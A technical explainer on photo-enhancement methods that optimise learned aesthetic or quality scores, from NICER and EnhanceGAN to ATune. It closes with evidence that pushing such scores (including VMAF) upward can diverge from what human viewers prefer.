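*Personalised aesthetics with residual adapters* (2019) does without controls and follows the slope for every pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers to change, compared with NICER's eight. NICER's few controls limit it to edits that a person could make with the same sliders.

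### NICER's objective and one update

At each step, NICER tries to reduce this quantity:

L = EMD(p, d) + γ × L2(K)

Here p is the rating distribution that NIMA predicts for the edited photograph, d is a desired distribution, and EMD is the earth mover's distance between them. K is the list of settings, each between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no change. L2(K) is a fidelity term that grows as the settings move away from 0, and γ, normally 0.1, controls its weight.

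NICER's target distribution gives 1 per cent of the votes to a mark of 6, 9 per cent to 7, 15 per cent to 8, 55 per cent to 9 and 20 per cent to 10, for an average of 8.84. Fischer and colleagues avoided a target of all 10s because it would have forced NIMA to extrapolate towards a "perfect" picture, which its training data did not contain. For the invented harbour photograph from the last section, whose marks run from 3 to 8, a distance with r = 2, as in NIMA's training, makes NICER's target most strongly favour moving votes from 7 or below to 8 or above, whereas a target of all 10s would most strongly favour gaining votes of 9 and 10. NICER's target is still far above the marks of most photographs, so it mainly gives the search a direction.

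Reducing this distance differs slightly from raising the average mark. The harbour and the masked figure both average 5.5, but the harbour is 0.48 from the target and the masked figure 0.42, because some people already gave the masked figure 9 or 10. In principle, then, NICER's objective somewhat favours pictures that divide people. It is doubtful that this matters much in practice, because NIMA predicts the spread of votes so poorly.

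The table shows one update for two of the eight settings. The slopes are invented, and L2(K) is assumed to be the sum of the squared settings. The previous update raised contrast by 0.020 and lowered brightness by 0.010.

| Step | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Current setting | 0.282 | 0.109 |
| After repeating nine tenths of the previous change | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Slope of the distance | −0.26 | +0.08 |
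| Slope of the penalty (0.2 × setting) | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Total slope | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Change (−0.05 × total slope) | +0.010 | −0.005 |
| New setting | 0.310 | 0.095 |

Repeating part of the previous change is called momentum, and it speeds up the search when successive slopes have the same sign. The negative slope for contrast means that more contrast would bring the predicted votes closer to the target, so NICER raises it. The penalty counteracts this increase, more strongly at higher settings. If the slope of the distance stayed at −0.05, contrast would settle where the two slopes cancel, at 0.25, or at 0.05 if γ were 0.5.

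### The nearest peak and the highest one

Following the slope leads to the nearest local optimum, where any small change to the settings lowers the score, but a better combination may exist further away. For a portrait taken against a bright window, for example, the score might peak at 5.6 when exposure is +0.2, fall to 5.4 at +0.5 as the window burns out, and rise to 5.9 at +0.8 once the face is clearly visible. If we ignore the penalty, NICER would start at 0 and stop at +0.2. An exhaustive search with 11 levels between −1 and 1 would find the higher peak at +0.8. NICER could also reach it if the user first moved the exposure slider past the dip.

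The clearest measurements of this problem come from searches for a camera viewpoint rather than for tone or colour. In *3D View Optimization for Improving Image Aesthetics*, Uchida, Kanamori and Endo (2024) built a three-dimensional scene from each photograph and looked for the camera position, angle and field of view with the highest aesthetic score. Following the slope of the score raised the average from 0.94 to only 1.40, and the pictures hardly changed. They then used CMA-ES, which tries batches of random settings and centres each new batch on the best of the last. This raised the average to 3.06 but took about five minutes per photograph.

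When the search could also change the picture's proportions, the average score rose to 3.36. In a test with 64 people, viewers chose these pictures 45.9 per cent of the time, the originals 12.5 per cent, and pictures from two automatic cropping methods the rest of the time. The test did not include the pictures found by following the slope, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the higher-scoring pictures to the lower-scoring ones.

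The search is difficult partly because the score changes unevenly. *Aesthetic Camera Viewpoint Suggestion with 3D Aesthetic Field* (2026) compares two ways of searching for a better camera viewpoint. Following the slope of a score computed from rendered pictures raised the score by 0.20 and 0.18 on two collections, while following the slope of a learned map of scores across the scene raised it by 0.46 and 0.43. Tone settings may cause less trouble, because a slider changes a picture gradually, while a small camera movement can hide or reveal an object. But the portrait example shows how the score could have a second peak even with one slider.

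### Two repairs for lighting

Fischer and colleagues found that NIMA, trained only on AVA, was insensitive to changes in lighting because AVA has very few badly lit pictures. This is a serious fault in a predictor used to set exposure. If the score barely changes as a photograph gets lighter or darker, its slopes for brightness and exposure are close to zero, and the search leaves those settings almost unchanged.

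The researchers therefore retrained NIMA's last layer with 3,000 pictures that they had edited to look badly lit, and lowered the scores of those pictures to match. As a result, part of what the predictor learned about lighting came from the researchers' judgement rather than from the contest voters.

The second repair changes the photograph before the search begins. NICER averages the red, green and blue values across the picture and combines them into a single brightness value, √(0.241R² + 0.691G² + 0.068B²), on a scale from 0 to 255. It then tries to bring this value between 98 and 158. If the picture is too bright, it stretches the range of tones and clips up to 5 per cent at each end. If the picture is too dark, it raises the brightness of each pixel by 20, or less in some cases. It leaves a picture alone if more than 60 per cent of a random sample of its pixels are black or white, which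 protects product photographs on plain backgrounds.

This step makes photographs more alike in brightness before NIMA scores any of them. Suppose a dusk scene has a brightness of 80 and a snow scene has 170. If the step raises the first to 100 and lowers the second to 155, the difference shrinks from 90 to 55. Researchers who found NICER's results unusually similar in brightness would need to measure how much of the similarity came from this step before attributing it to the preference score.

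The fidelity term gives no protection here, because all eight settings are still at 0 when the search starts from the adjusted picture. The rule also takes no account of the photographer's intention. A photograph of a night street with half its pixels black falls below the 60 per cent limit, so NICER would brighten it as it would an underexposed snapshot.

### How viewers rated the automatic edits

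Fischer and colleagues tested NICER without user input on 500 photographs from FiveK. Each of 51 people judged 30 sets of pictures, making 1,530 ratings in all. Each set contained the original, NICER's version and a version with random settings, and people placed the two edited versions on a scale with the original in the middle.

Raters preferred NICER's version to the random one in 93.0 per cent of cases, but to the original in only 53.7 per cent, or about 820 ratings to 710. The first result is good evidence that the search finds better settings than chance, though random settings are a weak comparison because they can darken a picture or drain its colour as easily as improve it. On a scale from 0 to 10, with the original at 5, NICER's versions averaged 5.3 and had a median of 5.23. The median was significantly above 5, but the improvement was small.

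The ratings also varied widely (variance 2.87, standard deviation 1.7). Fischer and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ greatly in what they find beautiful, but it could equally mean that NICER improved some photographs and spoiled others. With only about three ratings per photograph, the study cannot easily distinguish these explanations. In their second experiment, people could steer the editing themselves, and nearly all of them preferred the results to the original.

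The comparison with the original also tests the brightness adjustment and the search together. FiveK's originals are unprocessed, and some are plainly too dark, so NICER may have won some of its votes through the brightness adjustment alone. A fourth version in each set, with the brightness adjusted but no search, would have shown how much the preference score contributed.

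## Training an enhancer with the preference score in its objective

Training a network to make high-scoring edits avoids a new search for every photograph. During training, the network repeatedly edits the same few thousand photographs, a preference predictor scores the results, and the training software adjusts the network's weights so that later results score higher. The trained network then edits a new photograph in one pass, without the predictor.

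In *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained an enhancer for 5 million steps, running NIMA on one photograph at each step. An exhaustive search over 726 versions of each photograph would reach 5 million runs after about 6,900 photographs. NICER, which makes 50 small changes to each photograph, would reach that total after 100,000. Both search methods need more runs for every additional photograph, while the trained network needs no further runs of NIMA.

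A search can discard a version that scores worse than the original, but a trained network applies whatever edit its weights produce, even to a kind of photograph missing from its training set. Changing the objective also requires retraining the network.

### A reference edit plus a score

For each training photograph x, Talebi and Milanfar had a reference edit r. The network turns x into an output c(x), and training reduces this loss:

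l = f(r, c(x)) + γ × (10 − NIMA(c(x)))

The first part, f, measures fidelity as the squared difference between the output's pixels and the reference's. The second part shrinks as the NIMA score approaches 10, and γ sets how much it counts. Training keeps NIMA's weights fixed and adjusts only the enhancer's, by backpropagating from the score through NIMA to the output's pixels and then through the enhancer.

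Talebi and Milanfar made their references by running two older algorithms on the FiveK photographs, one that enhances tone and detail and one that removes haze, instead of using expert edits. The fidelity term therefore pulls the network towards an algorithm's output, including its mistakes, and the NIMA term can pull it away. In their examples, the network kept detail that the tone algorithm had lost in dark and bright areas.

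The enhancer, a context aggregation network with ten layers, was trained on 2,500 FiveK photographs and tested on the other 2,500. Each training photograph came up about 2,000 times. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each value depends on one position and its eight neighbours. In this network, the spacing between those nine positions doubles from layer to layer, until each output pixel depends on others hundreds of pixels away. This suits tone adjustments, because whether a pixel is too dark depends on the rest of the picture. The network produces finished pixels rather than slider values, so a user cannot see which adjustments it made or change them.

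Talebi and Milanfar set γ to 0.0001, which is less extreme than it sounds. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the squared differences are tiny, while 10 minus the NIMA score is usually around 5. The table shows three invented outputs for one photograph, with losses in thousandths, and assumes that f averages the squared differences over all pixels.

| Output | Squared difference | NIMA score | Loss at γ = 0 | Loss at γ = 0.0001 | Loss at γ = 0.01 |
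|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the reference | 0.00100 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 51.0 |
| Slightly adjusted | 0.00102 | 5.5 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 46.0 |
| Heavily adjusted | 0.01000 | 6.5 | 10.00 | 10.35 | 45.0 |

Without the NIMA term, the close copy has the lowest loss. With γ at 0.0001, the slightly adjusted version does, because its extra half point from NIMA outweighs a very small drop in fidelity. With γ at 0.01, the heavily adjusted version has the lowest loss, although its pixels typically differ from the reference by 26 levels out of 255, compared with about 8 for the other two. Talebi and Milanfar warn that large values of γ may cause unexpected distortions, because NIMA scores a picture without comparing it to a reference, and that small values bring hardly any visible improvement. They trained several enhancers before settling on 0.0001.

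Talebi and Milanfar also trained the same network with γ at 0, which isolates the effect of the NIMA term. With the term, the test photographs had a higher average NIMA score, and their scores varied less. But the network had been trained to raise that same score. Talebi and Milanfar judged for themselves whether the photographs looked better and did not ask viewers to vote.

### A classifier that learns alongside the enhancer

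In *Aesthetic-Driven Image Enhancement by Adversarial Learning*, Deng, Loy and Tang (2018) trained an enhancer called EnhanceGAN without reference edits. It consists of two networks trained together. The generator receives a poor photograph and chooses the edit settings. The discriminator learns to distinguish the edited photographs from good ones, while the generator learns to produce edited photographs that the discriminator classifies as good.

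Deng and colleagues took their labels from AVA. Their poor examples were 20,000 photographs with average marks below 5, including landscapes, animals and portraits, and their good examples came from the best 30 per cent of AVA's higher-rated photographs. They matched each poor photograph with five good ones of similar content, which makes it harder for the discriminator to tell good from poor by recognising attractive subjects.

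An enhancer trained against a fixed predictor can exploit the predictor's mistakes. If NIMA overrates a certain orange tint, Talebi and Milanfar's training does not correct the error. In EnhanceGAN, the discriminator also trains on the orange photographs as examples of edited pictures, so it can learn to score them lower. This correction may be slow, because the discriminator's learning rate is a hundredth of the generator's.

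One version of the generator sets a lightness curve designed to lighten dark areas and darken overexposed ones. It also sets two colour controls that stretch colours away from grey; a setting of 0.1 multiplies the distance from grey by 1.25. The other version mixes three Photoshop colour filters: cooling, warming and underwater. Deng and colleagues recognised that one photograph can have several good edits, so the generator proposes 49 groups of settings, gives each a probability and averages the top three. If the three differ widely, the average may match none of them.

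The objective includes two safeguards. A fidelity term compares what an object-recognition network detects in the photograph before and after the edit, and a second term penalises edits that the discriminator scores below the original. With both terms, the edited photographs averaged 0.573 on a separate aesthetic model. Removing both lowered the average to 0.527, while the unedited photographs averaged 0.479.

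Deng and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank five versions of each of 100 photographs: the original, Photoshop's automatic correction, a professional's edit and the results from both generators. First place earned 10 points, second 7.5, and so on down to 0. The generators averaged 5.19 and 5.29, and the professional 5.23. Because the scores for all five versions must average 5, the original and the Photoshop version together averaged about 4.65. The better generator beat that average by only about a quarter of a place in the ranking. EnhanceGAN matched the professional, but the differences in average score were small. Either the versions looked much alike, or viewers disagreed strongly and their preferences cancelled out.

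### Rewards for a sequence of edits

EnhanceGAN and the method of Talebi and Milanfar need derivatives through the editing step, but reinforcement learning does not, because it learns from the results of edits it has tried. In retouching, the state is the current picture, an action is one adjustment, such as raising the exposure, and the reward is a score for how much the action helped. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

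Suppose the reward for each edit is the change in a preference score. A photograph starts at 5.0, more exposure raises it to 5.4, more contrast lowers it to 5.3, and more saturation raises it to 5.9. The rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.6, which add up to 0.9, the difference between the last score and the first. A policy trained on the total can learn to accept a temporary fall that leads to a better result, whereas a program that accepted only improvements would have refused the contrast step.

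Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of operations that makes a picture resemble retouched ones. In *Distort-and-Recover* (2018), Park, Lee and colleagues also used it to train a policy that adjusts the colours of the whole picture. They needed only good photographs, not pairs of original and retouched versions. They distorted the colours of each photograph and trained the policy to recover the original. They found that reinforcement learning suited this scheme better than earlier supervised methods did. The method needs no preference score, because the researchers' choice of photographs determines what the policy learns to produce.

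Damaged photographs can also train a preference predictor. For *Creatism*, a Google project that made landscape pictures from Street View panoramas, Fang and Zhang (2017) first tried a general predictor trained on AVA. As they raised the saturation of an example picture, its score kept rising even after the colours had become excessive. They explain that highly rated AVA photographs are often more saturated than ordinary phone pictures, and AVA has no deliberately oversaturated examples with low marks, so the predictor learned to reward saturation but not to recognise when there was too much.

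Fang and Zhang therefore trained a separate score for saturation, using about 15,000 highly rated landscapes from the photography site 500px. They made six versions of each photograph with random saturation, scored the original 1, and lowered each version's score in proportion to its colour difference from the original, down to 0 at 6 per cent. In the same example, this score peaked at a specific saturation. However, Fang and Zhang had removed black-and-white and pale photographs to get a "colorful professional landscape" style. Training on muted landscapes would have put the peak at a different saturation.

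### Tuning a camera's settings

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ATTIQA*, used a learned score as the reward for tuning the software that turns a camera's raw sensor data into a colour picture. They first trained their predictor to rank pictures by sharpness, contrast, brightness, colourfulness and noise, using rankings from CLIP. They then trained it on KonIQ-10k, so its score predicts ratings of technical quality rather than contest marks. When they changed the brightness and contrast of pictures step by step, the score was highest at moderate levels and fell on either side, so raising such a score need not push those settings to an extreme.

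The policy chose 16 settings for tone, colour, noise reduction, sharpening and texture, and learned from 730 raw photographs. Kwon and colleagues describe a reward made up of the predicted score alone, with no fidelity term. They then processed FiveK's raw photographs with the trained policy and showed 60 people 200 pairs, each with the policy's version and expert C's. People preferred the policy's version 58 per cent of the time. Even if each pair counted as one vote, a result that far from 50 per cent would occur by chance about one time in 40.

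This is good evidence that raising a learned score can produce photographs that people prefer to an expert's, but it doesn't establish why. Kwon and colleagues describe their versions as more colourful and vivid than expert C's, and they told voters that colour, sharpness and expressiveness were signs of good quality. Someone who slightly preferred a less vivid edit might have chosen the vivid one to follow the instructions. Nine of the 16 settings control noise, sharpness or texture, whereas the FiveK retouchers mainly changed brightness and contrast, so part of the advantage may have come from crisper detail. Kwon and colleagues did not ask people to compare expert C's versions with photographs produced by the camera software's default settings, which would have shown how much of the 58 per cent came from the tuning.

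### Retouching faces

In *BeautyGRPO*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an image-editing model that redraws a portrait instead of adjusting sliders. Existing reward models mostly judged a picture as a whole, so the team built one for faces from 10,000 preference pairs. Its criteria are skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and whether the person still looks the same. Three language models that accept images judged each pair first, people then checked the judgements, and senior experts settled disagreements, so the reward partly reflects the language models' judgements.

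In this kind of training, the editing model makes several retouched versions of one portrait and the reward model scores them. The training software then converts each reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the software makes the last version more likely and the first less likely. Rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.01 and 3.02 give the same advantages. A difference too small for anyone to see can therefore influence training as much as a large one, even if it is only an error in the reward model.

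The model needs random noise to produce different versions, but on a face the noise builds up into visible flaws. A model trained only to imitate retouched examples had an average NIMA score of 4.69. When Yang and colleagues used an existing method that adds noise freely, the average fell to 4.57. To prevent this, they pull each version towards an anchor, a highly rated retouch from their collection. The pull is strongest at the first step of generating the picture, when the overall structure forms, and falls to zero by the last step. The anchor is not part of the loss, so the model can still get a higher reward by departing from it. With this change, the average NIMA score was 5.12. NIMA was not the reward, so this rise is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the score used for training.

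In a study with 100 participants and 20 portraits, people chose this model's version as the best of five 63 per cent of the time. The imitation-trained model came second with 12 per cent. The results also moved further from the reference retouches. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, fell from 36.0 to 33.7 decibels, meaning roughly 70 per cent more squared error. Yang and colleagues argue that some references contain blemishes that their model removes, so a perfect copy would be a worse retouch. The votes support this argument, but a measure of facial similarity also fell, from 0.973 to 0.952. A small loss of likeness may matter more to the person in the picture than to a stranger choosing the most attractive version.

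### ATune's 13 attributes and 10 million photographs

*ATune*, which Adobe researchers released in November 2026, returns to ordinary sliders and to learning from damaged photographs. It describes a picture with 13 measurements. Eight are for tone: brightness, contrast, shadow depth, highlight level, local contrast, haze, and clipping at black and at white. Three are for colourfulness, colour temperature and tint, and the last two are for sharpness and noise. Brightness, for example, is the median of the logarithm of pixel intensity. The researchers looked for measurements that respond to their own attribute, are mostly unaffected by the others, and barely change when someone resizes or compresses the file. They divided the usual range of each attribute into 100 equal steps, called buckets.

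The training collection holds 10 million commercial stock photographs. The researchers made five damaged copies of each, with two or three defects per copy, such as wrong exposure, weak contrast, a colour cast, haze, blur or noise. Exposure errors range from 0.6 to 2.2 stops in either direction. For every copy, they recorded the 13 attributes, the change in each that would restore the original, and how much the restoration would raise quality. They measured quality with the LIQE predictor and expressed it as a percentile of the stock collection.

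Suppose a beach photograph is at the 80th percentile, and a dark, faded copy of it is at the 50th. The model receives the copy's attributes, a numerical summary of what the picture shows, the starting percentile and the requested rise of 30 points. The correct answer might be to raise brightness by 18 buckets and colourfulness by 12. In one training example in five, the photograph is undamaged, the requested rise is zero and the correct answer is no change. These examples teach the model to leave a picture alone when the user asks for no improvement.

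The stock photographs are thus the target for every edit. *ATune* warns that large-scale automatic enhancement could make photographs look more alike, close to the style of the training collection. The concern is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure whether this happens.

### Setting the dial and moving the sliders

To edit a new photograph, the user sets the desired percentile, which is 99 in the main tests. If the photograph starts at the 36th percentile, the user is asking for a rise of 63 points, which is the median for the FiveK test photographs. The median rise in training was only 25 points. In a test collection of phone photographs, 47 per cent of the requests were for a rise of more than 89 points, which is larger than 99 per cent of the rises in training, so the model has to extrapolate for these photographs.

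The model predicts how much each attribute should change, and the search then moves an ordinary editor's sliders to reach those targets. It also tries to keep the other attributes unchanged, and penalises any attribute that ends up further from its target than it began. On photographs not used for tuning, the search came within two buckets of 82.8 per cent of the targets in RawTherapee and 77.3 per cent in darktable, both free editors. The same model works with both because it predicts changes to the picture rather than to the sliders, whereas Park and colleagues' policy is tied to its own set of operations.

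Unlike NICER or PhotoAgent, *ATune* never scores its trial pictures, and it uses LIQE only to find the photograph's starting point. If LIQE overrated a strange combination of contrast and colour, a search that maximised LIQE's score could find and keep that combination. ATune's search has no way to discover the error, because it stops when the attributes reach their targets, whatever score LIQE would give the result. For the same reason, setting the dial to 99 does not guarantee a photograph at the 99th percentile.

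LIQE's errors can still affect the edits through the training data. If LIQE penalises blur especially heavily, large rises in its quality score will often go with large increases in sharpness, and the model will learn to sharpen when the user requests a large rise. This may be one reason its edits are often sharper than those of competing systems. The researchers also used preference scores to choose the dial's main setting. They tried 90, 97 and 99 on 500 photographs and kept 99 because it scored highest with five predictors not used in training. This choice also raises a score, but it sets one number for everyone rather than adjusting the sliders for each photograph.

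In the human study, ATune received 54.3 per cent of the votes against GPT-6 Astra and 50.5 per cent against Claude Opus 5, two general AI models that set the sliders in the same editing software. It received 46.3 per cent against networks trained on expert edits from the test collections, which is within the margin of error of a tie.

### What the median discards

The model predicts a distribution over possible changes, because many different edits can improve a photograph. The distribution is a mixture of five Gaussians, or bell curves, in 13 dimensions, and it captures which changes tend to occur together. But *ATune* takes the median of each attribute's predicted change separately and applies only those medians. This invented example shows a prediction with three options and leaves out the small spread around each.

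| Option | Probability | Change in brightness | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and cool | 40% | +20 | −15 |
| Bright and warm | 20% | +20 | +15 |
| Dark and warm | 40% | −10 | +15 |

The two bright options have a combined probability of 60 per cent, so the median change in brightness is +20. The two warm options also add up to 60 per cent, so the median change in warmth is +15. The search would therefore aim for a bright, warm photograph, the least likely of the three, because taking the medians separately ignores the model's link between brightness and warmth.

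The median can also fall between two options. If half the probability is close to +20 and half close to −10, the median is about +5, a change to which the model assigns very little probability. An option with less than half the probability can disappear. If the model gives a 55 per cent chance that a misty scene needs no change in haze and a 45 per cent chance that it needs a large one, the median is close to zero, and the search does not change the haze. The median is a cautious, stable choice, and it summarises the five Gaussians well where they overlap. The researchers do not report how often the predictions split into distinct options, so it is unclear how much information the medians lose in practice.

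Each damaged copy has one correct answer, its original, but the model is uncertain because several originals could have produced a similar copy. The options reflect this uncertainty, not the tastes of different people. A dark street, for example, might be an underexposed afternoon or a well-exposed evening. A photographer would often want to choose between these interpretations, but the dial does not offer that choice. Turning it changes how large an improvement the user requests, and everyone who chooses the same percentile for the same file gets the same edit.

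## When the score rises and people do not agree

An enhancement pipeline that keeps raising a photograph's preference score can reach a point where further edits increase the score but people like the photograph no better, or like it less. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen even when the predictor is accurate on ordinary photographs.

Suppose people's average mark for a photograph with contrast setting c is 5 + 2c − 4c², which peaks at c = 0.25. The predictor was trained only on photographs with settings between 0 and 0.2, where the curve is almost straight, so it learned the line 5 + 1.2c.

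| Contrast setting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average mark | 5.00 | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Preference score | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.24 | 5.60 | 6.20 |

Between 0 and 0.2, the predictor is off by at most 0.04. But a search for the highest score leads to 1.0, where the predictor has no training examples and people dislike the result. Fang and Zhang's first predictor failed this way when its score kept rising with saturation.

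Searching for the highest score also favours edits that the predictor overrates by chance, even among familiar-looking ones. If people liked 726 versions of a photograph equally, and the predictor's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring version would score about 0.3 above the average. Real errors are less independent because neighbouring settings produce similar pictures, so the true effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of versions tried.

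A score can rise without good reason on three kinds of picture. The first has an exaggerated edit, such as a very blue sky, that may please viewers in a quick comparison even though it no longer resembles the scene. Votes can then rise with the score and hide the problem. The second has an edit that viewers do not notice, so votes split about evenly. The photograph is unharmed, but anyone who relies on the score will believe it improved. The third has visible damage, such as halos around edges or lost detail in the shadows, which is the easiest problem to detect because people vote against it.

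### Nine scores and 157 raters

The best current evidence on enhanced photographs comes from *ATune*, which compares its edits with those of other methods using both automatic scores and human judgments. It applies nine no-reference scores, from eight published predictors, to 1,881 photographs: 499 from FiveK, 382 portraits from PPR10K and 1,000 phone photographs from SPAQ.

For the human study, the researchers drew photographs at random from the same collections. Raters on a crowdsourcing platform saw two edits of one photograph side by side and picked the better one or said they were about the same. The 157 raters made 9,253 choices on 1,837 pairs, with at least five choices per pair. The vote shares below exclude ties, which were 9.8 per cent of answers.

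| ATune compared with | Pairs on which more scores favoured ATune | Votes for ATune | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 64% | 50.5% | 46.8–54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 75% | 54.3% | 50.3–58.3% |
| NeurOP and AdaInt | about 79% | 46.3% | 41.5–51.2% |

NeurOP and AdaInt are networks that imitate expert edits. The study tested each on photographs from its own collection (FiveK for NeurOP, PPR10K for AdaInt) that neither had trained on. In both collections, ATune's edits averaged higher on eight of the nine scores. The raters' votes are compatible with a tie or a modest preference for the other networks, but not with the large advantage for ATune that the scores suggest. ATune did worst in the votes in the comparison where its lead in the scores was largest.

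When ATune was compared with GPT-6 Astra, the votes and the scores favoured the same system, but by very different margins. ATune tied with Claude Opus 5 overall, but received 44.2 per cent of the votes on FiveK (38.4–49.8) and 56.1 per cent on PPR10K (49.3–62.8).

Three of the nine scores are connected to ATune's training: the LIQE score and the two from Q-Align, which the researchers used to select the stock photographs. These scores could therefore be higher for ATune's edits even when raters do not prefer them. In the comparison with Claude on FiveK, four scores were significantly higher for ATune and two for Claude. Excluding those three scores leaves two for each, which is closer to the votes.

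These results show that the scores can fail to predict which of two competent edits people will prefer. They don't prove that ATune over-optimised a score, because its search aims at target attributes and doesn't maximise any score.

On the test collections, no dial setting below the 99 used in the main tests did better on any score. The raters never compared edits made at different settings, so the study cannot show whether 99 is past the point where people stop agreeing with the scores. The raters also did not compare ATune's edits with the unedited photographs.

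### How often each score matches the raters

*ATune* also reports how often each score picked the edit that most raters preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Pairs on which it matched most raters | Ties to ATune's training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Align, quality | 64.0% | Yes |
| DeQA-Score | 61.9% | No |
| QualiCLIP | 58.9% | No |
| LIQE | 58.6% | Yes |
| TOPIQ | 57.3% | No |
| Q-Align, aesthetics | 56.5% | Yes |
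| LAION predictor | 54.1% | No |
| CLIP-IQA | 53.4% | No |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 53.1% | No |
| Majority of the nine scores | 61.3% | |
| One rater, compared with the others | 67.3% | |

The last row is the sensible standard for comparison, since raters often disagree about which edit is better. Against it, Q-Align's quality score does well and several of the others are barely useful. When trained on AVA, the LAION predictor would order about 76 per cent of pairs from that collection as voters did, but here it matched raters on only 54 per cent. Part of the drop comes from noise, because an AVA average rests on about 210 votes and a majority here on as few as five. The task is also harder because two edits of one photograph have the same subject, so a predictor can't rely on which subjects people like, as it can with AVA pairs, which usually show different scenes.

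The comparison with NeurOP and AdaInt shows why it is misleading to count how many scores favour an edit. DeQA-Score was the only one of the nine scores that rated the NeurOP and AdaInt edits higher, and it matched the raters most often, on 65.3 per cent of those pairs. Q-Align's quality score matched them on 65.2 per cent. The other seven matched them on between 49.6 and 55.7 per cent, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence about what people like.

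### Sharpening and picture size

To see whether the extra sharpness of many ATune edits affected the results, the researchers divided the pairs into thirds by how much sharper ATune's edit was. In the comparison with Claude, the share of pairs on which more scores favoured ATune rose from 39 per cent in the least-sharpened third to 75 per cent in the middle third and 77 per cent in the most-sharpened. ATune's share of people's votes in the same thirds was 49, 55 and 45 per cent. Extra sharpness seems to raise the scores without making the edits much more appealing to people.

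The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the votes, and the three groups contain different photographs, so it suggests an explanation but does not establish it. A second analysis suggests the same explanation. Across the six scores without ties to training, the sharper of ATune's and Claude's edits tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.58 on FiveK, 0.67 on PPR10K and 0.28 on SPAQ. A pipeline that could sharpen freely could therefore raise such scores easily.

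The scores also depend on image size. For ATune's edits of FiveK photographs, the median rise in PaQ-2-PiQ score was 1.78 at the input size PaQ-2-PiQ's developers chose and 6.99 at full size. This difference reversed the order of ATune and Claude.

Scoring above an expert is not good evidence of success. On FiveK, Q-Align scored the originals 0.091 below expert C's versions and ATune's edits 0.078 above them. Yet ATune's edits differed from expert C's in colour as much as the originals did. No rater compared the two sets of edits, so we don't know whether people would also prefer ATune's.

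### How contrast raised a video score

Even a score that compares each picture with its original can rise after ordinary contrast adjustments. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov et al., 2019) found this for VMAF, a video quality measure developed by Netflix and its university partners. VMAF combines several measurements using a formula fitted to viewers' ratings.

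On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original, fell from 0.88 to 0.86. A mild sharpening filter also raised VMAF on that video, although the frames before and after look almost identical. The same kind of filter did not raise it on a video of a crowd running. The researchers tested only four videos and did not ask viewers to judge them.

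Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a memo from Netflix, traced the problem to two of VMAF's components. One of them, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. For each small area it estimates a gain g, the factor by which contrast has changed. If the edit adds no noise, VIF for that area is

VIF = log(1 + g²R) / log(1 + R)

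where R compares the strength of the original signal with the noise assumed in human vision. An unchanged area has g = 1 and a VIF of 1. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 makes g = 1.5, and if R is 3, VIF rises to log(7.75)/log(4), or 1.48. By this measure, the edited picture holds more of the original's information than the original did. A component that measures lost detail can also exceed 1 when contrast increases.

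Li tested both kinds of edit on one uncompressed frame, with VMAF's usual cap of 100 switched off. He also introduced a NEG ("no enhancement gain") mode, which stops added contrast from raising either component's score.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF with NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |

NEG barely changed VMAF's agreement with viewers on two collections of compressed video. Li accepts that viewers can prefer added contrast or sharpness if someone applies it well. He worries that VMAF overestimates the benefit when an edit goes too far, and says that engineers comparing video compressors want to measure compression alone. Photo enhancement can't use NEG directly, because a pipeline that is supposed to add contrast to a flat photograph needs a score that distinguishes enough contrast from too much, and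 NEG gives no credit for any increase.

### What viewers thought of the higher-scoring videos

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) asked 114 people to compare original and edited versions of six videos, and collected 1,584 answers. In direct comparisons, viewers chose the original 58.3 per cent of the time, although the edits had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average. The researchers conclude that most of the versions were visually indistinguishable, but the average may also hide edits that viewers clearly liked or disliked.

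The viewers' ranking of the edits supports the second reading. They gave the highest ranking to a tone-mapping method, which redistributes brightness across the picture and raised VMAF by an average of 37. They gave the lowest to a combination of gamma correction and sharpening, even though it raised VMAF by almost as much, 35.

Across 618 videos, the researchers tuned a form of histogram equalisation that works on one area at a time. It raised VMAF by up to 218.8 per cent, but where the score rose by more than 50, the picture usually looked worse. NEG was harder to exploit, though gamma correction with sharpening still raised it by 5.9 per cent on average and by as much as 23.6 per cent. In June 2026, Bampis, Li and colleagues announced a new version of VMAF in *VMAF v1*. NEG is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of their post, also titled *VMAF v1*.

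The clearest case of visible damage involves still images. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained a small network to alter images before JPEG compression so that they would score better on a chosen quality measure. In a test with 531 people, the altered images had the higher VIF in 76.3 per cent of comparisons, but people preferred them in only 1.3 per cent. With LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network, the altered images scored better in 90.0 per cent of comparisons and people preferred them in 32.2 per cent.

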